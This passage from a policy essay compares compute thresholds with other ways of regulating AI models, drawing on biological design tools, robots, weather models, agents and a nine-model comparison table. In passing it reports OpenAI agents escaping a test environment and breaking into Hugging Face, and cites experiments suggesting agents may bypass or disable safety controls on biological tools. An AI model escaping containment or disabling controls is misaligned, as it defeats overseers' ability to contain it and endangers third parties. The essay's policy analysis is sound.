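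Some researchers think the reassuring trials understate the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, want benchmarks that measure how well a model can guide a user through all the key elements of a task. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that others have exaggerated the importance of hands-on skill, and that current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding laboratory procedure. The second point is evidence about the quality of the instructions, whereas the 153-person trial measured what novices managed to do.

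Obtaining materials is another barrier. Many companies that make DNA to order screen the requested sequences, often by comparing them with known hazardous ones. This screening can be less effective when an AI-designed sequence differs from anything known. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, says that upgraded screening software can detect some of these sequences but will need to keep adapting. The danger of a design tool therefore depends partly on how well DNA suppliers screen their orders.

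These doubts weaken the case that every Red tool is a false negative, but don't eliminate it. The case depends on what "could contribute to severe harm" means. If any useful step counts, the thresholds miss at least several dangerous biological models. If the tool must make the difference between failure and success, nobody has yet shown publicly that the thresholds miss any.

### Robots, cars and weather models

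There is much less evidence for robots, driving systems and weather models, and most of it concerns reliability. These models can cause accidental harm, such as when a robot drops something heavy, a car misreads a junction or a forecast misses a storm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar failures in general-purpose AI, which can perform badly when conditions differ from those in its training and leaves people fewer chances to intervene when it acts on its own.

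A system trained with little compute can still kill someone if it controls a vehicle. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. At that time, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered DeepMind's two Go programs but not the car's software.

One fatal crash is serious but probably not the kind of severe harm that compute thresholds are meant to address. California's SB 53, for example, targets catastrophic risk. A driving model could come closer to that level of harm if a company installed it in a million cars, because they would all share any fault. The scale of harm would depend far more on the number of cars than on training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about shared faults in AI agents built on one base model, though it says evidence of such failures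 in deployed systems is limited.

For this kind of hazard, more compute may make a model safer. In the scaling studies, longer training made weather forecasts more accurate, and larger RoboJEPA models controlled a robot arm better. If better predictions lead to fewer accidents, a rule that selects the models with the most compute would tend to select the more reliable ones. But people may trust a better model more and check it less, so its rare failures could do more damage.

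Existing test results cannot settle how hazardous embodied models below the thresholds are. Even the largest RoboJEPA model often failed to grasp an object, which is usually harmless in a laboratory but could injure someone if the robot were lifting a patient. The danger depends on the robot's weight and speed, what it is holding and whether a person can stop it, and the model's training record includes none of these.

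Most studies compare weather models by average error, but a model with a low average error can still do badly in a rare hurricane, when a mistake matters most. Even then, the model causes harm only to the extent that its forecast is worse than whatever forecasters would otherwise have used. One bad prediction would probably do little harm at a forecasting agency that compares several models, but it could do much more at an agency that relied on a single AI model, whether that model took 10^20 or 10^24 FLOP to train.

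Robots could also contribute to deliberate harm by doing laboratory work for people who lack the skill. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which OpenAI's language model o4-mini-high wrote scripts that directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly. BioMARS, which combines language and vision models with a two-armed robot, grew and maintained cells about as well as people working by hand. Neither study involved anything harmful, but both suggest that automation could lower the barrier that the trials with novices measured.

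### When a general agent uses a narrow tool

The laboratory robots are examples of a broader problem. A general language model can operate a specialised tool, and together the two may be able to do things that neither could alone. A protein model usually needs someone who can install the software, prepare the data and interpret the output. A language model may be able to do all of that but be worse at designing proteins. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, expects that within a few years people will ask AI agents biological questions, and the agents will use a suite of narrow tools to answer them.

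To test whether seven language-model agents could take the first steps, Lee and colleagues wrote 61 questions about choosing a biological tool for a task. They asked each question three times in each of two formats, one open-ended and one with a choice of 53 tools. Many of the agents scored around 80% on questions that simply described a function, such as designing a protein, but all of them did worse on questions that described a realistic design problem. The two sets contained different questions, so some of the drop may come from the questions themselves.

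The researchers then asked the agents to run EVEscape and ESM3 on simple exercises. The agents could often navigate the software and complete the main steps, but most were inconsistent, frequently because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues did not examine whether the proteins would work, so the study measured the agents' ability to run the tools, not the danger of the results.

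*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* reaches a similar conclusion after testing six frontier models with a different set of protein-design tools, including AlphaFold 3. Three models refused every task. The other three varied in performance, and even the leading ones were inconsistent in planning and in using biological information.

Agents seem to be improving quickly. In an older OpenAI test that Lee and colleagues cite, a specially fine-tuned model scored 10% on a task using AlphaFold, and the other models scored zero. The tasks differ too much to measure a trend. But in August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reported that Anthropic's Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an early step in developing a drug. Companies have released stronger models since Lee and colleagues published their results in June, so the failures they found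 may already be out of date.

A compute threshold works badly for such a combination. Suppose an agent trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP uses a protein tool trained with 10^21 FLOP. The tool adds only one part in 20,000 to the combined total, even if it provides the ability that matters most. Replacing it with a harmless tool trained with the same amount of compute would leave the total unchanged. The rules also don't add the two figures together, because the models have separate weights and neither is a modification of the other.

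The general threshold offers some protection here. An agent trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold, so its developer must evaluate it and could include biological tools in the evaluation. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, closed-weight frontier models often refused risky requests, or a filter blocked the requests. A user could avoid these safeguards by choosing an open-weight model below the threshold, if it was good enough to run the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove many safeguards from open-weight models.

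Testing each model separately can mislead. A language model may look safe because it designs poor proteins, and a protein tool may look safe because a novice cannot operate it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evaluators generally test individual tools, which makes it unclear whether their results overstate or understate the risk. The results would overstate it if the remaining steps were much harder than the one tested, and understate it if an agent could link several tools together.

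Adding controls to the specialised tool may not solve the problem either. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include frontier model developers, cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable such controls. It recommends coordinated protections across the agent, the tool and the systems that connect them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, examines a wider combination of frontier models, biological data and the equipment that turns digital designs into physical products.

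It is also unclear who should test agents in combination with biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum thinks some frontier developers are well placed to evaluate how their agents use these tools, but says they cannot monitor every tool. A university group that builds a small protein model has even less information, because the agent that eventually runs the model may not exist when the group releases the weights.

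## Compute thresholds and their alternatives tested on the same models

Lawmakers can use training compute to decide which AI models need scrutiny. They can also consider how many tasks a model can do, its field, whether it can perform particular dangerous tasks, its training data, which products contain it, and the size of its developer. Most laws and proposals combine two or three of these criteria, but a prominent American argument in 2026 was about the compute figure itself.

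### The dispute over 10^25

A compute threshold alone is the simplest rule to apply. Supporters accept some errors because they would use the threshold only to choose which models to evaluate, but they disagree about where to set it.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published a framework for federal legislation with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of the figure in the California and New York laws and the same as the EU's. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

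David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October to what he called an "Anthropic-written safety bill" circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the opening of his post on X. He conceded that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

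Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five elements for such a law, including risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that 10^25 FLOP was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that smaller firms would bear some of the costs and that well-funded laboratories could absorb them more easily.

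At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. Sacks's objection to compute thresholds is therefore strong against a bill that uses compute alone. It is much weaker against Anthropic's June framework as published, because the framework's financial condition would exempt almost all start-ups. The objection would still apply to a fast-growing company that passed $500 million in AI revenue while its models remained well behind the best.

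On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in the discussion below backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which California also counts.

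McCandlish argued that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, so the size of a training run was a poorer guide to capability than outsiders assumed. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic saw 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53.

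If the threshold is meant to capture general models, the disclosure is the clearest evidence so far of false negatives. Claude models write, program and answer questions across many fields, yet a threshold of 10^26 misses most of those released this year. The hypothetical weather model described earlier would exceed that threshold, using twice as much compute.

The disclosure does not show how common such misses are across the industry. McCandlish did not say which models fell below the threshold. In the discussion on backslashN's page, Vladimir Nesov notes that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. If so, the California threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable models and misses the tier below. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, who may therefore need more compute to reach the same abilities.

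It does weaken Sacks's comparison, because the training total for the Claude models concerned is less than ten times 10^25, not a hundred times. Anthropic has an interest in the argument, since it proposed the lower figure. But McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so it would be an odd way to burden rivals.

McCandlish's other example is less convincing. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 figure, but a law's definition of a reportable incident can matter just as much. Under Anthropic's framework, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes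 death or bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that adds to catastrophic risk. A break-in at a software platform could fall outside both clauses, whatever the compute threshold.

### Would a lower threshold catch more narrow models?

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would bring in very few narrow models. Even Evo 2, which has the highest published training compute among the game-playing, weather and biological models, is below both thresholds. Video generators are the models most likely to fall between the two, and people disagree about whether they are narrow.

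However, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would leave less room below it for narrow models. A genome model would reach it with 4.5 times Evo 2's compute instead of 45 times. If developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable general models, and regulators will have the same reason to lower it again.

Nesov guesses that the training methods that became available in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective as before. Two more gains of that size would, by the same reasoning, justify a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Evo 2 would then be above the threshold and the large ESM3 close to it, although neither model had changed. A threshold that is lowered as general models need less compute will therefore cover more of the narrow models unless lawmakers add another condition.

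### Adding generality or subject matter

The EU, California and New York combine their compute thresholds with a test of breadth. This test lets lawmakers lower the threshold to cover a larger number of general models without also covering Evo 2 or a large weather model. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI oversight law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

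The vagueness of "significant generality" affects few of the models considered here. A more serious objection is that requiring generality excludes dangerous narrow models. Defenders can reply that other laws could cover those models, but that reply works only if such laws exist.

Anthropic's framework has no explicit test of breadth. Its general description covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but its formal criteria are limited to compute and money. On those criteria, a wealthy company whose only large model forecast the weather would be a covered developer once that model passed 10^25 FLOP. The company would then have to test the model for risks involving biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research, and these tests would probably be short but would have no purpose.

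A domain-specific threshold sets a lower compute figure for a field that lawmakers consider dangerous, as the 2023 US executive order did for biology. The main objection is that danger does not clearly rise with compute in that field.

Supporters could answer that a threshold need not rank models by danger if it triggers only a notice to the government. At 10^23 FLOP it would cover a handful of known models, so including some unnecessarily would impose little burden. This reasonably answers complaints about burden, but it doesn't help with missed models, which probably include most of the tools that the Global Risk Index rated most concerning.

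### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold applies when a model can perform a listed task. For biology, a regulator might list designing a protein toxin that DNA suppliers' screening software does not recognise, predicting mutations that help a human virus evade antibodies, or writing the genome of a working virus. A small model that could perform one of these tasks would face the same duties as a large one.

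Anthropic expects that lawmakers may eventually need such a rule, because "the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall". California's government is moving in a similar direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that include independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment.

Much of what such a rule would need does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure models, define thresholds or set up the bodies that assess them. Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluators exists yet. It also worries that companies would choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies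 could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

A test can also miss an ability that a user later brings out by fine-tuning the model, connecting it to other software or trying harder than the evaluator did. A model's success on a test for a dangerous ability is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. For general models, supporters can reply that evaluators will improve if governments fund the work and a compute threshold keeps the number of models manageable. For narrow biological models, a compute threshold would select the wrong models to test. Expert review could select them instead, as in the Global Risk Index.

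OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure between compute and capability. Developers would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. They would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

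Reinforcement learning explains much of the difficulty. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Loss would be even harder to use for narrow models. A weather model's error in predicting pressure can't be compared with a language model's error in predicting words, whereas compute is at least measured in the same unit, arithmetic operations, for both. Within biology, models with lower loss can perform worse, as they often did in predicting the effects of mutations.

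### Controlling hazardous training data

Regulators could instead restrict the data that gives a model dangerous abilities. Database operators might release certain records only to approved researchers, or a law might require developers to get permission to train on them. Some biosecurity researchers favour tiers of access, with the strictest controls on data that links a pathogen's genetic sequence to traits such as how easily it spreads. Developers have already chosen to leave some pathogen sequences out of the training data for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

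This approach suits biology because data limits biological models more than compute does. It would also apply to a small model trained on a few dangerous records, which a compute threshold would not cover. But many pathogen genomes have been public for years and have been widely copied. Researchers needed data on only 110 human viruses to undo part of Evo 2's data exclusion. Vaccine developers also need much of the same information.

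The best answer to that problem is to focus on data that nobody has collected yet. The National Academies' report found that good data on virulence and transmission are scarce. A laboratory that measured how thousands of mutations affect transmission could restrict access to the results from the start. This could stop the next generation of models from learning the most dangerous relationships between mutations and traits, though existing sequences would remain public.

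Data controls are of little use for embodied AI because a robot may injure someone even when its training data, such as recordings of a robot folding shirts, is not hazardous.

### Product law for robots, cars and medical devices

Product law already covers many of the dangers of embodied models. It applies to a finished product and its intended use, regardless of how much compute went into the software. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that the bill did not take into account whether a company had deployed a system in a high-risk environment, which is the starting point for use-based rules.

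The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer of a warehouse robot also has to consider the robot's moving parts, its emergency stop and the people working nearby. These affect the risk of injury much more than whether the controller took 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP to train.

Vehicle regulators can act before or after a sale. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own compliance and the national road-safety agency can order a recall. In November 2023 the driverless-car company Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. A recall like this addresses a shared fault because it reaches every car that runs the same software.

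Whether medical-device law applies to software depends on the purpose the manufacturer claims for it. A protein-structure predictor for laboratory research is not a medical device. Software built on the same network but sold to diagnose a disease generally would be, and the company selling it would have to show that it was safe and worked as intended.

Product law offers weak protection against deliberate misuse. A student who downloads a protein-design model and uses it to look for toxins has not bought a machine, vehicle or medical device, and the developer never intended that use. The rules also apply only after someone has built a product around the model. Supporters can reply that accidents are the main known danger from robots and cars, and that lawmakers can deal with weapons separately. This argument is convincing for a delivery robot but less so for an automated laboratory, where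 the same equipment can make a medicine or a poison.

### Regulating large developers

Some rules apply to companies instead of models. California already imposes most of its serious duties only on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic would use a similar figure or a high level of research spending. Sacks says he could accept some rules if they applied only to "true frontier companies". The two sides agree more about limiting rules to certain companies than about the compute threshold.

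Part of the case for regulating companies is that some dangers come from how a developer works. Poor security can expose all of a developer's models, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Anthropic's framework would require a covered developer to publish a report every six months on the risks of all the models it offers to outsiders, as well as substantially riskier models it uses internally. Most Claude models could therefore fall below a compute threshold and still appear in the report if another Claude model made Anthropic a covered developer.

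The obvious weakness of this approach is small groups, because university laboratories and young companies produce many of the biological tools that worry experts. California's November recommendations would instead set baseline standards for "all AI companies". These would cover a small protein-design business as well as thousands of harmless companies, so the burden would depend on what the standards required.

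The second part of Anthropic's framework recommends investing in defences, including disease surveillance and stockpiles, against biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates". These measures would help against a dangerous model of any size, though Anthropic warns that they take years to build. They would reduce the damage from a model that a threshold misses, but they would not help a regulator identify it.

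### Nine models under eight rules

Applying these approaches to the same models makes their errors easier to compare. The table uses two compute thresholds because the American dispute is about which to choose. The other rules need more exact definitions:

- The generality rule covers a model above 10^25 FLOP that can competently do a wide range of tasks.
- The biology rule is the old American threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, ignoring the developer's nationality and legal form.
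- The ability rule covers models that can design highly toxic molecules or dangerous viruses.
- The data rule covers models trained on controlled data about human pathogens or toxic chemicals.
- Product law covers models that their developers intend for a machine, vehicle or medical device.
- The developer rule applies Anthropic's financial condition to every model a company makes, without a compute figure.

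The chemistry model is the drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues used to generate toxic molecules in 2022. The robot controller is π0, and the video world model is from the first Cosmos family. The general model is any Claude model covered by McCandlish's statement.

Only the Claude model clearly belongs to the generality target. Cosmos is disputed, and the other seven are narrow. For the hazard target, a model counts if it could provide a useful step towards severe harm. Evo 2, the chemistry model and the Claude model count, the last because Anthropic considers biological and cyber attacks plausible near-term dangers of frontier systems. xTrimoPGLM-100B is unclear, because skill with proteins does not by itself show that a model could help design a dangerous one.

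| Model | 10^26 alone | 10^25 alone | 10^25 and generality | 10^23 for biology | Dangerous abilities | Hazardous data | Product law | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| GraphCast | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| AERIS | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
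| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Undecidable | Undecidable | Missed | Missed |
| Evo 2 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Undecidable | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Chemistry model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Undecidable | Undecidable | Missed | Missed |
| π0 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Cosmos | Missed | Undecidable | Undecidable | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
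| Claude model below 10^26 | Missed | Undecidable | Undecidable | Missed | Undecidable | Undecidable | Missed | Caught |
| **Errors, generality target** | 1 (1 unclear) | 0 (2 unclear) | 0 (2 unclear) | 3 (1 unclear) | 0 (5 unclear) | 0 (4 unclear) | 2 (1 unclear) | 2 (1 unclear) |
| **Errors, hazard target** | 3 (1 unclear) | 2 (3 unclear) | 2 (3 unclear) | 2 (1 unclear) | 0 (4 unclear) | 1 (3 unclear) | 4 (1 unclear) | 5 (1 unclear) |

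"Missed" means only that the rule does not cover the model, which can be the correct result, as it is for GraphCast under both targets. A case is unclear if the rule's result cannot be determined or if it is disputed whether the model belongs in the target. A different judgement could turn an unclear case into an error.

Whether the Claude model exceeds 10^25 is uncertain because McCandlish gave only an upper limit. It probably does, since he expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models into scope. The classification of Cosmos depends on whether a regulator counts one model or the whole family and, under the generality rule, on whether varied video makes a model general.

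Adding a generality test does not change these results, because no clearly narrow model in the table reaches 10^25. But at a threshold of 10^23, the test would exclude AlphaGo Zero, xTrimoPGLM-100B and Evo 2, which compute alone would catch as false positives for the generality target.

The ability rule makes no definite errors, but this is only weak evidence in its favor because four of its nine results are undecidable. Evo 2 might count if the regulator's list included any working virus, since a fine-tuned version has helped design viruses that infect bacteria, but it might not if the list included only viruses that infect people. The chemistry model's result depends on whether evaluators may reverse its objective, since its developers normally used it to avoid toxic molecules.

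The data rule is hard to apply to the chemistry model for a similar reason. A model can learn to avoid toxic molecules by training on toxicity records, so controlling those records would also affect research on safer drugs. xTrimoPGLM-100B would be covered if the controls extended to the viral proteins in ordinary public databases. The rule doesn't cover Evo 2 because its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, but it could apply to someone who later added them.

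Product law scores poorly partly because the table tests it against two targets it wasn't designed for. It covers π0 once a manufacturer sells a robot containing the model, which helps prevent accidents but counts as a false positive for both targets. The developer rule covers AlphaGo Zero and GraphCast only because Google owns the laboratory that made them. Also applying a compute threshold of 10^25 to each model would exempt both.

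The hazard scores also depend on how "useful" is defined. Under the stricter test, a model is useful only if it makes the difference between failure and success. On present public evidence, neither Evo 2 nor the chemistry model meets that test, so missing them would be correct and the biology rule would be wrong to catch Evo 2.

These counts are not error rates, because the nine models illustrate different problems and are not a sample of the models that developers train. Adding ten more Claude models that fall below the 10^26 threshold would raise its errors under the generality target from one to eleven, while ten small weather models would add no errors and make the existing one a much smaller share of the total. The counts also give the same weight to needless paperwork for a weather model as to missing a model that could help someone make a weapon.

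### Cost, timing and ease of checking

A company's size is the easiest of these criteria to check, since large companies already keep audited accounts. A regulator can usually apply a financial test before training begins. "AI-derived revenue" is harder to check when a company uses AI throughout its products, because someone has to decide, for example, how much of an advertisement's price comes from the model that selected it.

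Compute is also easy to measure and known before training, but only to those with access to the developer's records. The large laboratories normally keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would hurt the company competitively. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that pretraining an Opus 4 model took about 3 × 10^26 operations on some 50,000 H100 chips. He has since halved his estimate of the number of chips.

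Nesov's estimates also show a problem with FLOP as a unit. He had assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit numbers and now thinks 16-bit numbers are more likely. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, but a FLOP threshold normally counts each operation the same. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by about a factor of two.

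A developer can usually judge generality from the design and the planned training data, before the expensive part of training. The assessment costs little for a weather model but may need lawyers and benchmark tests for a video model. Checking a data control is harder because an inspector has to examine the records themselves, and a user can add the excluded material after the inspection.

Evaluators can test a model's capabilities only once it exists, and good tests are expensive. They may require biologists, laboratory work and trials with human participants, and evaluators must take care not to create the danger they are measuring. Developers can test unfinished versions during training or use pretraining loss to forecast a language model's strength, but neither method replaces a test of the final model. By the time that test takes place, the company may already be using the model internally.

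Anthropic's framework would give covered developers six months from the start of the rules to begin working with an independent evaluator, because outside testing will take time to organise. Under its draft legislation, compute would help determine whose models receive attention, but the government's power to block a model would depend on estimated harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft would allow the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

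*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting too long for better evidence may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring developers to disclose information that can guide later laws. For general models, a compute threshold can start the disclosure process before training ends.

The timing of an assessment matters most for a small biological model with open weights. Training may take only a few days, and after publication nobody can recall every copy. A regulator would have to assess the model's abilities between training and release, and would first have to know that it existed. Neither a general compute threshold nor a rule for large companies would require a university group to report the model, so a research funder or the supplier of sensitive data might be the only outside body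 able to ask for a test in time.
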